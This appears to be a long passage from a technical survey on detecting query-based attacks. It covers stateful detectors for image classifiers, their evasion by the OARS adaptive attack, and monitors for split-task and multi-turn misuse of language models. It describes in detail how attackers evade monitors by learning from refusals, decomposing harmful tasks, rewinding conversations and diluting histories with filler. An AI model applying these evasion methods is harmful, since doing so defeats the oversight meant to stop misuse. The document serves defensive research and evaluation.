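At its normal setting, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless queries in each of the four test sets. The rate was higher for pictures that resemble each other. Li and colleagues collected 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, and Blacklight flagged 0.37% of them on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It also flagged 1.74% of about 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities.

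The researchers removed exact copies before both tests. The Flickr pictures included about 1,036 copies per search word (1.3%), and the video frames included 33,227 (5.7%). Blacklight would match all of these, because identical images have identical fingerprints. Counting them would raise the share of flagged queries to roughly 1.7% on Flickr and 7% for the videos.

A service can safely answer these exact repeats by returning its first answer each time, the measure suggested earlier against averaging.

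### One account or the whole service

Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, object to Stateful Detection mainly because it keeps a separate history for each account. In one attack they traced, Stateful Detection flagged 6 of 328 queries and the classifier answered the rest. In the 2020 version of their paper, they let attackers continue on new accounts after each ban. Five attacks on CIFAR-10 then succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time against Stateful Detection, and never against Blacklight.

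They also report that Stateful Detection caught less than 2% of attack queries. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the detector can flag at most one query in 51, which is just under 2%. The low figure reflects how the system responds to a match, and doesn't mean the encoder failed to recognize the images.

Pooling everyone's queries would remove the advantage of switching accounts, but Stateful Detection becomes too slow when the history is large because it compares each new query with every stored one. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, Li and colleagues measured a delay of 12 seconds per query, while the classifier needed 50 milliseconds. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds. It looks up each of the query's 50 hashes in an index and counts which stored image comes up most often. Its lookup time hardly changes as the history grows, and a million fingerprints take up about 2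 gigabytes.

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) also pools all users' queries, but uses a perceptual hash, a short code designed to be similar for images that look similar. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), PIHA smooths away fine detail, separates color from brightness and divides the picture into blocks. Within each block, it records which pixels are brighter than their neighbors. Blacklight's designers had decided against perceptual hashing because it can treat different photographs of the same thing as copies. When they tried a common perceptual hash, it flagged over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the video frames. They did not test PIHA, which came later.

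The same comparison by Feng and colleagues includes IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware in industrial equipment. It arranges a program's code as a grid of numbers and encodes the grid much as Stateful Detection encodes a picture. Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks went on to defeat all of these detectors.

| Detector | Whose queries it compares | What it stores | Stored queries needed for a match | Response |
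|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful Detection | One account | Encoding | 50 | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | Everyone | Sample of segment hashes | 1 | Refuses the query |
| PIHA | Everyone | Perceptual hash | 1 | Refuses the query |
| IIoT-SDA | One account | Encoding | 11 | Refuses the query |

Blacklight's method also works on some text. Li and colleagues replaced each word of a film review with a list of numbers representing its meaning, then rounded and hashed the numbers as before. Blacklight caught at least 99.7% of the queries in three attacks on a review classifier and flagged 0.49% of harmless ones. These attacks change a review a little at a time, so most segments stay the same. Rewriting a whole prompt for a language model would leave far fewer segments to match.

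### Copying a model or putting it to another use

Attackers can also copy a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute on them. These inputs need not be near-duplicates, so *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines the overall pattern of distances between queries instead of searching for close pairs.

For each query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers who generate artificial inputs tend to change each input by a fixed amount, so the distances bunch around a few values. Once a client has sent about 100 queries, PRADA runs a Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score is low.

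On handwritten digits, PRADA caught two copying attacks within 40 queries of their switch from real images to artificial ones. It caught a slower attack after 5,560 of its 10,000 queries, and raised no false alarms. On traffic signs, PRADA missed one attack that happened to space its images so that the distances between them looked natural. A stricter test caught it, but raised many false alarms for a simulated customer who sent successive photographs of the same sign, as an approaching car would.

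An attacker can also hide the pattern with filler queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this would take at least three to ten times as many filler queries as attack queries, and they found suitable filler hard to generate. Spreading the attack over enough accounts would also defeat PRADA.

Adversarial reprogramming makes someone else's model do a different job for free. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker places a patterned frame around a medical image and sends it to a classifier trained on everyday objects. Each diagnosis corresponds to six of the classifier's labels, so an answer such as "goldfish" might stand for a type of skin lesion. The same frame has to work for all the medical images, and finding it takes tens of thousands of queries with slightly different frames.

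The researchers reused Stateful Detection with a newly trained encoder. The detector made 83% to 97% of the possible detections, so the attacker would have needed 779 to 2,266 accounts. The encoder was poor at its training task, correctly judging whether two photographs showed the same kind of object only about 63% of the time. The detector probably worked anyway because two attack queries resemble each other far more than two photographs of the same kind of object, such as goldfish, do.

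The attacker reached similar accuracy with just 73 to 461 accounts by first designing the frame on a different classifier and using the service only for final adjustments. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who also tried to evade the detector.

### Attacks that leave no history

Attackers who do more of their work offline send fewer queries, which makes them harder to detect from a query history. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who learn as much from each query as they would from seeing inside the classifier. Blacklight detected every attack of one type, which took about six queries on average, but only 81% of attacks of another type, which took about three.

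In the most extreme case, mentioned earlier, the attacker prepares the image entirely on a substitute model and sends it once. This often works because classifiers trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, an effect known as transfer. Chen and colleagues trained a substitute on the same images as their target, which favors the attacker. A simple one-step method then fooled the target on 74% of images. Making the target give one particular wrong label was harder, and a more elaborate method succeeded on 19%.

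To cover this gap, they combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made using several other models so that it learns to label such examples correctly. The substitute used in the test was not one of those models. The table shows how often the classifier made a mistake or gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Images sent to the classifier | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
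|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (errors) | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| One-step attack, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Stronger attack, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Stronger attack, chosen label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

With the extra training, the classifier made hardly more errors on altered images than on unaltered ones. But it made nearly twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as before, which affects every user.

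The query history was still needed after the training. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 95% of images against the combined defense, but it triggered an average of 391 detections. Li and colleagues paired Blacklight with the same kind of training on CIFAR-10. Their substitute-model attack never succeeded, and Blacklight detected the query-based attacks as well as it did without the training.

Neither defense helps against an attacker who will accept any mistake on any picture. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels about one ordinary photograph in 13. An attacker can find a mislabeled photograph by sending unrelated ones, which are unlikely to match anything in the history.

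## Do the image defenses survive an attacker who knows about them?

None of the four detectors compared in the last section withstood an attacker who adapted to it. In 2023, Feng and Hooda attacked them with OARS, a method that uses a defense's refusals to learn which queries the defense will accept. On several datasets, OARS raised the attack success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

They tested Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and face photographs of 307 people, and IIoT-SDA on industrial malware. They adapted six attacks. NES and Square use the classifier's confidence scores, while HSJA, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack need only the label it predicts. Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries for each of 100 images or files, and the detectors stayed on throughout.

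The standard versions of the six attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. The table shows the share of images on which the attacks succeeded with OARS, followed by the average number of queries per success. NES, HSJA and QEBA had to make the model output a specific wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success for the other three.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet |
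|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 83% (1,646) | 100% (10,551) | 92% (8,578) |
| Square | 93% (218) | 99% (191) | 84% (173) | 87% (203) |
| HSJA | 82% (1,615) | 76% (2,811) | 50% (27,620) | 91% (29,998) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 95% (1,384) | 50% (37,924) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 67% (155) | 93% (1,006) | 100% (1,892) |
| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 90% (915) | 38% (4,262) | 46% (1,278) |

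On the face dataset, success ranged from 70% to 100% across both detectors. On the malware dataset, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time, and the sixth, the Boundary Attack, succeeded 30% of the time. "Almost 100%" therefore describes the best attack on each dataset, which an attacker is free to choose.

An attacker could beat Stateful Detection without OARS by running the standard attacks and switching accounts after each ban. This took between 2 and 21 accounts. The Boundary Attack needed 14, compared with the 288 detections Chen and colleagues recorded. The later test accepted any wrong label, which explains part of the difference. At the fake-account prices given earlier, even 21 accounts would cost about $5 in the United States and $100 in Japan.

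The extra queries were cheap too. NES needs about 900 queries to attack an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 when it uses OARS against Blacklight. Cloud services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the defense added less than $1 to the cost of that attack. The largest increase, for HSJA on ImageNet, was about $18.

### Why refusals help the attacker

Blacklight refuses queries that are too similar to earlier ones and answers the rest, so each response tells the attacker which side of the similarity threshold a query fell on. Because the threshold stays the same from one query to the next, the attacker can use each response to narrow down where it lies.

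This knowledge helps an attacker only if queries beyond the threshold are still useful. Suppose a detector refuses any image within a distance of 1 from a stored image. It would block an attack that normally moves in steps of 0.1. Steps of 10 would get past the detector, but the answers would reveal little about which direction to take. If steps of 1.1 still give a rough idea of the direction, the attacker can stay just outside the threshold and use more queries to make up for the less informative answers.

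Query blinding, the disguise that Chen and colleagues tried, alters images without accounting for the defense's similarity threshold. Some alterations are too small to avoid a match, while others are large enough to distort the model's answer. Feng and Hooda found that query blinding mostly failed against Blacklight and PIHA, although the Square attack reached a 35% success rate in one case.

On CIFAR-10, SurFree succeeded against Blacklight on 79% of images when the attacker replaced refused queries but did not use the refusals to estimate the threshold. Under the same conditions, NES and HSJA, which need many nearby queries to estimate a slope, stayed at 0%. NES reached 99% and HSJA 82% only when the attacker also learned from the refusals.

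Because Blacklight refuses queries instead of banning accounts, an attacker can learn from each refusal and lose only that query.

A service could try to hide its refusals by returning misleading answers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10 with blocked queries made to look like ordinary failed attempts. With 5,000 queries per image, OARS succeeded 50% of the time when combined with HSJA and 1% when combined with BAGS, a random-search attack. The researchers' own reinforcement-learning attacks reached 78% and 98%. Hiding refusals weakened OARS but did not protect Blacklight from an attacker who could learn from ordinary answers.

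### The cost of a wider threshold

The obvious response is to loosen the threshold so that less similar images also match. Feng and Hooda tried this with Blacklight, requiring about 30% of the hashes to match instead of half. The share of harmless queries flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9% in a test on about a million small images. If these errors are independent, a customer who sends 100 unrelated pictures would have a 60% chance of at least one refusal, up from 18%. All six OARS attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because they automatically spaced their queries farther apart.

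*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* explains the problem mathematically. Suppose an attacker adds random noise *δ* to an image with *d* values, and the noise has standard deviation β in each value. The detector flags the noisy copy if its encoding lies within a distance τ of the original's. The encoder can scale distances between images only by factors between *K*ₗ and *K*ᵤ.

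The two encodings are at least *K*ₗ‖*δ*‖ apart, so the detector can only catch copies for which ‖*δ*‖ is at most τ/*K*ₗ. Raising τ catches more of them, but it also catches ordinary images that lie within τ/*K*ᵤ of each other. Let *M* be the average distance between two ordinary images. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, at least 1 − *K*ᵤ*M*/τ of ordinary pairs lie within that distance. If the defender wants no more than a share α of ordinary pairs to match, τ can therefore be at most *K*ᵤ*M*/(1 − α). Putting the two limits together gives

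detection rate ≤ P(‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ) × *M*/(1 − α))

The right-hand side falls as α gets smaller, and also as β grows, because ‖*δ*‖ is roughly β√*d*.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the detection rate, and that limit is often very high. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.05 moves an image by about 2.8, while the pairs of images that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used were about 20 apart on average. At those distances, the formula allows a detection rate of practically 100% with no false positives. It also understates the defender's difficulty, because α is the rate of false matches per pair of images, and a service compares each query with every image it has stored. With a million stored images, a false match rate of one pair in a billion means that about one harmless query in 1,000 is flagged.

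The same paper's experiments, which are more informative, measured false positives on up to a million images and detection on 100 images with different amounts of noise. For both Blacklight and PIHA, better detection always came with more false positives, and more widely spaced attack queries made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01. Wider spacing also made the attacker's estimate of the best direction less accurate. A threshold therefore still slows an attack, although the query counts for OARS suggest that attackers can often tolerate the delay.

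Simple changes to the detectors didn't stop the attacks. Feng and Hooda adjusted Blacklight's fingerprint settings while holding false positives at 0.2% of queries, and every attack they tried still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the fingerprint with each of two common perceptual hashes, NES succeeded on 99% of images with one and 96% with the other. With Blacklight and PIHA running together, attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time, and a service that runs both also gets the false positives of both.

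### Linking many queries together

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), the 2024 method mentioned at the start, looks for evidence that builds up across many queries. Li and colleagues, a different team from Blacklight's, designed it to work in four steps:

1. The system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity falls below a low cutoff.
2. It adds up the similarities along the links in each connected group.
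3. It uses Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, to find groups with unusually high totals. The test subtracts the average total from the highest one and divides the result by the standard deviation.
4. A small neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group with more than 15 queries and decides whether it looks like an attack.

Suppose a detector refuses queries that are more than 50% similar to an earlier one. An attacker who keeps every query at 40% similarity never triggers it. After 200 queries, the attacker's group has 199 links, whose similarities add up to about 80. For ten holiday photographs with links of 30% similarity, the total would be 2.7. The average similarity would barely distinguish the two groups, which is why QPA uses the sum.

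The researchers ran the same six attacks with OARS on four image datasets. Average success against QPA was 4%, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The highest rates against QPA were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. On some images these two attacks succeeded within ten queries, before QPA had a large enough group of queries to examine. QPA needed about 20 queries on average to flag the standard attacks, while the older detectors needed about five.

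QPA also rarely flagged harmless queries. In a test with standard attacks, where 99% of the queries were harmless, it flagged 0.04% of the harmless ones. It flagged 0.23% of frames from videos of faces, compared with 32% for Blacklight and 24% for PIHA. Blacklight's designers had measured only 1.74% on video frames, but they had first removed exact copies. Without its neural network, QPA flagged more than 5% of harmless queries in a test with HSJA.

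OARS could react to QPA's refusals during the test, so this was a real attempt at an adaptive attack. But OARS treats a refusal as a sign that the query was too close to an earlier one. QPA may refuse a query because of the rest of its group, so the refusal is a poor guide to the next step. The researchers did not test an attack aimed at the graph itself. They also trained the neural network on the same types of attack they used in the tests, so the results don't show how well it would recognize an unfamiliar pattern.

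The QPA paper discusses two ways around the defense and rejects both by argument. According to the paper, larger steps would make the attack less effective. Waiting for the daily reset of the query history would take an average of 333 days, because a typical attack needs 6,721 queries and the attacker could send only about 20 a day. Some attacks would take much less time. SurFree needs only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, where QPA took an average of 45 queries to flag it, so by the same arithmetic the attack would take four days.

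### Tuning the encoder against disguises

In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) still compared pairs but tried to improve the similarity measure. They started with CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on a huge collection of images and captions. They left CLIP unchanged and trained 20 small sets of numbers that the system adds to every input.

The training works on pairs of altered copies of the same image. For copies *a* and *b*, it minimizes

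L = −log(e^(s(*a*,*b*)/*t*) / Σₖ e^(s(*a*,*k*)/*t*))

where *s* is the similarity of two encodings, *t* is a constant and the sum runs over images in the same training batch. The loss is small when *a* is much more similar to *b* than to the other images. Half of the total loss comes from ordinary alterations such as cropping. The other half comes from copies with adversarial changes, which teach the encoder to recognize an image even when someone has tried to disguise it.

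Without a defense, seven standard attacks succeeded on 90% of images on average across five datasets. With AdvQDet, none succeeded. AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, while Blacklight detected about half within five. AdvQDet is fast partly because most attacks start by submitting the unaltered image and then a noisy copy. Blacklight still held average success to 1%, so the two defenses stopped these attacks almost equally well. They differed much more against OARS, whose average success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 87% against Blacklight and 0% against AdvQDet.

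Wang and colleagues then went further than QPA's designers and attacked AdvQDet's tuned CLIP encoder directly. One simulated attacker knew the original CLIP encoder, and another knew every detail of the tuned version. Both used this knowledge to make their queries look different to the encoder while attacking the classifier. AdvQDet still detected both attackers within the first five queries, although the second lowered the similarity scores slightly.

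This is the strongest adaptive test of the three repairs, but it has gaps. The researchers report similarity scores for the first 50 queries on ImageNet but no success rate for these two attackers. Their main comparisons also omit the false-positive rate. An encoder trained to match very different versions of one picture might also match different pictures of the same scene, and the results don't show how often that happens.

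The size of the store is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing 100 queries from each of a million users would need 191 gigabytes, or half that at lower precision. Comparing one query with a million stored encodings took them 3 to 8 milliseconds. At that rate, comparing it with all 100 million would take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, so a large service would probably use a faster, approximate search.

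### Following the model's scores over time

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) argue in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that approximations can create weaknesses. Designers usually use a quick similarity measure instead of a slower one they would prefer, so an attacker can look for images that are close by the slow measure but far apart by the quick one. The researchers evaded Blacklight this way at its recommended settings, even with its secret salt, and without the long probing that OARS needs. In earlier tests by Blacklight's designers, the salt had stopped every attempt.

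Lee and colleagues' defense has two phases. The first is a similarity check that rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does and adds randomness the attacker can't see. It catches images that are less alike but also flags more harmless ones, which the second phase tries to clear. The second phase tracks the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first image in a group over the later queries.

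During an attack, this confidence tends to drift, because each query builds on earlier answers. It might go from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86. For similar pictures from a fixed camera, the researchers expect it to vary without a pattern, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.93. To tell these cases apart, they use the Ljung-Box test, which calculates

Q = *n*(*n* + 2) × Σₖ ρₖ²/(*n* − *k*)

where *n* is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are *k* queries apart. The defense flags the group if Q is too large to be a likely result of chance. The service can run this test even if it only shows users the label, because it can still see the scores itself.

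In one experiment, the researchers tested the new defense and Blacklight on 100 sequences from five standard attacks and 300 harmless sequences, each with 50 queries. The harmless sequences were random images, noisy copies of a single image, or successive frames from a camera. The new defense flagged every attack sequence and no harmless ones on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight also flagged every attack sequence, but flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones too. When the researchers tuned it to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 53% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet.

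A second experiment mixed attack queries with a larger number of harmless ones. Its "false positive rate" of up to 6% is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, not the share of harmless queries that were flagged. The figure for Blacklight at its default settings was 42% on ImageNet.

The camera test is encouraging, but a classifier's scores can also change steadily on real footage. As a car approaches a camera, the classifier may become steadily more confident that it is a car. A short attack could also finish before the defense has enough data. The defense needs at least 15 similar queries before it examines the scores, and it took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Square attack needed an average of only 17 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

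Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against the first phase, using HSJA and the Boundary Attack on 20 images per dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with 20 images, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores, even though detecting that drift is the new part of the defense.

### What a good detection rate can hide

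Blacklight's results against standard attacks did not predict how it would perform against OARS. All six standard attacks had a 0% success rate, but with OARS their success rates ranged from 38% to 100% on the three image datasets. Standard tests can even rank defenses in the wrong order. On the three datasets where Li and colleagues tested both Blacklight and PIHA, PIHA caught 77% of standard attack queries and Blacklight caught 67%, yet OARS succeeded slightly more often against PIHA (88% of images) than against Blacklight (84%).

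Using a known adaptive attack is better, but the result depends heavily on how well the researchers run it. The table shows the success rates that three teams reported for OARS against Blacklight.

| Team | HSJA, CIFAR-10 | HSJA, ImageNet | Boundary, CIFAR-10 | Boundary, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Hooda | 82% | 50% | 98% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100% | 93% | 100% | 37% |
| Lee and colleagues | 0% | 35% | 0% | 55% |

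The teams used different classifiers and query limits, but these differences hardly explain a drop from 98% to 0%. Lee and colleagues' version of OARS may have been weak on CIFAR-10. If so, its failure there is little evidence that their defense is robust. Wang and colleagues' result is more convincing because the same attacks that failed against AdvQDet defeated the older detectors. Li and colleagues' OARS figures for Blacklight and PIHA match Feng and Hooda's to the percentage point on all three datasets the studies share, so they may not come from a new run.

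Even against an undefended model, standard settings can make an attack look much weaker than it is. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that the BAGS attack succeeded on 5% of CIFAR-10 images at its standard settings and on 100% after it was tuned with reinforcement learning.

Outside researchers do not appear to have published tests of QPA, AdvQDet or the 2026 score-based method. The three teams did not compare their defenses with one another, and outsiders still tend to test their attacks on Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, describes Blacklight as state of the art and reports evading it. In a convincing test of these defenses, outsiders would design attacks against what is new in each one, check that the same attacks defeat an older detector, and report false positives at the same threshold.

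## How can a language model service notice misuse building up in one conversation or account?

Detectors for image models look for similar queries, but when someone splits a harmful task into several requests to a language model, those requests may look unrelated. One might be a factual question and the next a request to tidy up some code. A monitor for a language model therefore has to assess what the requests could accomplish together.

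Similarity between requests is a useful clue when someone keeps rewording a refused request. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of refused requests and for sudden changes in what a user is trying to do. These signals are weaker when an attacker splits the task across several requests or escalates gradually.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested Llama Guard 3, an open model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, on jailbreaks and on the pieces of split tasks. They report its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on pieces. After training on a fifth of the prompts from the same test, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks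 and 0.76 on pieces.

### Rereading the conversation after every message

In the simplest design, a second language model, the monitor, reads the whole conversation each time a message arrives and estimates how likely it is that the requests together serve a harmful purpose. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the conversation. Otherwise the main model answers, and the monitor reads everything again after the next message. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, points out that the service can act once enough evidence has built up, before the conversation ends.

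Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests. Their monitor reads only the user's side of the conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), who reused the data and prompts in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report the main result of that work, which is that among ten monitor models, a small model given worked examples or told to reason step by step beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. The DecomposedHarm data on agents, AI systems that use tools, has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful ones contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

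The 2025 scoring gave a monitor full credit for any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the first request counted as a success, even if nothing had yet pointed to harm.

Rereading the whole conversation after each new message also takes more computation as the conversation grows. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once does 30 readings, while one that rereads everything after each new message does 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465.

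### Carrying a state forward

A cheaper monitor keeps a short summary of the conversation and updates it with each message. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built one at the company Highflame. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model turns the user's new message into a list of numbers, giving more weight to words that tend to matter in attacks.
2. A recurrent network, a type of neural network with a memory, combines this list with its state, which consists of 2,048 numbers per layer.
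3. A classifier looks at both the updated state and the new message's own numbers, so that a blatantly harmful request stands out even after a long harmless conversation.
4. The system flags the conversation if the classifier's estimate of harm is high enough, and otherwise carries the state forward.

The network updates each number in the state by the rule

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z* × *c*

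where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old value, *c* is a candidate for the new one, and *z* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network chooses. If the old value is 0.2, the candidate 0.9 and the weight 0.3, the new value is 0.41. When *z* is close to 0, a message leaves the state almost unchanged. A well-trained network can therefore ignore harmless filler and hold on to earlier evidence.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations, a fifth of them malicious. They tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. The table compares it with some of the other monitors they tested. The false-positive rates are approximate, calculated from the detection rates and the share of flags that were correct.

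| Monitor | Attacks caught (conversations) | Harmless conversations flagged | Average turn of detection | Delay per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 4.2 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.8 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.0 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 3.4% | 5.7 | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 6.1 | 43 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 1.8% | 8.0 | 77 ms |

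The attacks had a median of seven turns, so a flag at the fourth turn often leaves time to intervene. The delays for GPT-5 nano and Azure include the time to reach a cloud service.

The developer ran this test on its own system, and the harmless conversations differed from the attacks in ways that could have improved its results. They came from different datasets and were shorter, with a median of four turns. A monitor that checks every turn has more chances to flag a longer conversation.

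*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows that conversation length can make a misuse detector look more accurate than it is. The researchers generated 7,525 gradually escalating attacks and trained classifiers to separate successful attacks from failed ones by how the conversation moved between topics. The AUC was 0.991, but almost all of this came from length, because failed attacks used all eight turns allowed while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some signal was present after two turns, so early warning may be possible, but the signal is much weaker than the first result suggested.

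*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a state made of interpretable quantities that track how far the conversation has drifted, how much the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. A reviewer could check these more easily than thousands of unlabeled numbers.

A company that runs its own model can also build the state from the model's internal activity. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. Their monitor has only about 350,000 adjustable numbers and updates its state with every token (a word or part of a word). They divided records of agents' work into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The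 researchers had set the monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a separate set.

They also replayed attacks that outside testers had developed against Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the response, and the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. In a replay, however, the attackers can't adapt to the new monitor.

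### Reviewing one user's separate conversations

A monitor that covers only one conversation has no record of what the user did in earlier ones. *Magnet* tested how much this helps an attacker by splitting two harmful tasks into pieces and giving the pieces to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate conversations. A run counted as successful if it produced at least half of what the full task required. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across separate ones. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful increase.

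Attackers can also hide failed attempts by starting again. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that can return to an earlier point in a conversation after a refusal and use what it learned to try a different continuation. With Beam's defenses held fixed, it achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, and 84% within 256. The abandoned attempts don't appear in the final transcript, but they would appear in the account's full query history.

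Magnet's detector keeps an inventory of the attack components each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each type of attack needs, and after each conversation the system adds any that the user obtained to the inventory. Suppose an attack needs five components and the threshold is three. A user who obtains the first component in one conversation, the first and fourth in another, and the fifth in a third now has three different components, so the system flags them. Repeated and irrelevant conversations add nothing to the inventory, so filler can't displace earlier evidence.

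The drawback is that the inventory only grows. Suppose each conversation gives an ordinary user an independent 2% chance of obtaining each of the five components. The user then has about a 5% chance of having at least three of them after ten conversations, and a 98% chance after 100. Real components are not independent, but a service would still need to let old ones expire or ask a reviewer whether they fit together. The detector also can't find an attack until the experts have thought of it.

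### Measuring the attacker's gain and the chance of detection

Catching split requests matters most when they give the attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore measured both how much a protected model helps and how easily a monitor can spot the attempt. Their attacker has a weak open model that answers anything and access to a stronger model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a task into pieces, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The gain is

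Δ = *r*ₐ − *r*ᵥ

where *r*ₐ is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes correctly with the strong model's help, and *r*ᵥ is the share the weak model completes alone.

This measure needs tasks that the weak model can't do and the strong one won't do if asked directly. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions and kept those that several capable models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually got wrong. About 1% met these criteria, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions. They treated the capable models' shared answer as correct, so some answers in the key may be wrong.

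On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1% of the time when asked directly and 19% under the most successful jailbreak. Splitting the questions into pieces raised accuracy to 51%. The weak model alone did little better than guessing, which would get about 25% right, so splitting gained the attacker roughly 25 percentage points over using that model alone. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces, so even this attack left many refusals in the history.

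The gain was smaller for cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions. The gain also depended on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, got 73% of the biology questions right by itself and gained nothing from GPT-5's answers, so monitoring a service can't prevent misuse that an attacker can carry out without it.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried to detect attackers by showing a monitor the user's most recent queries. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out of view. Their improved monitor scores every query separately and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history. With each new query, a language model reads those 30 and classifies whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the service refuses further requests.

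The test used simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries. The harmless users' queries were questions on related hazardous topics that models normally answer, which makes this test harder than one on ordinary traffic. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The choice of model therefore seems to matter as much as the query history.

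Even with the improved monitor, only 13% to 19% of flagged users were harmful when the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful users. The paper reports the remaining 81% to 87% as a false-positive rate, but the share of all harmless users who were flagged could be much lower.

These figures stayed about the same as harmful queries became rarer, from one in ten to one in 4,000. The researchers consider this a strength, but it is weak evidence that the monitor withstands dilution, because the steady figures probably reflect how many users in the test were labeled harmful. If the histories were no longer than 400 queries, over 90% of the "harmful" users at the lowest rate would have sent no harmful query, and no monitor could identify them from their queries.

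### Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate

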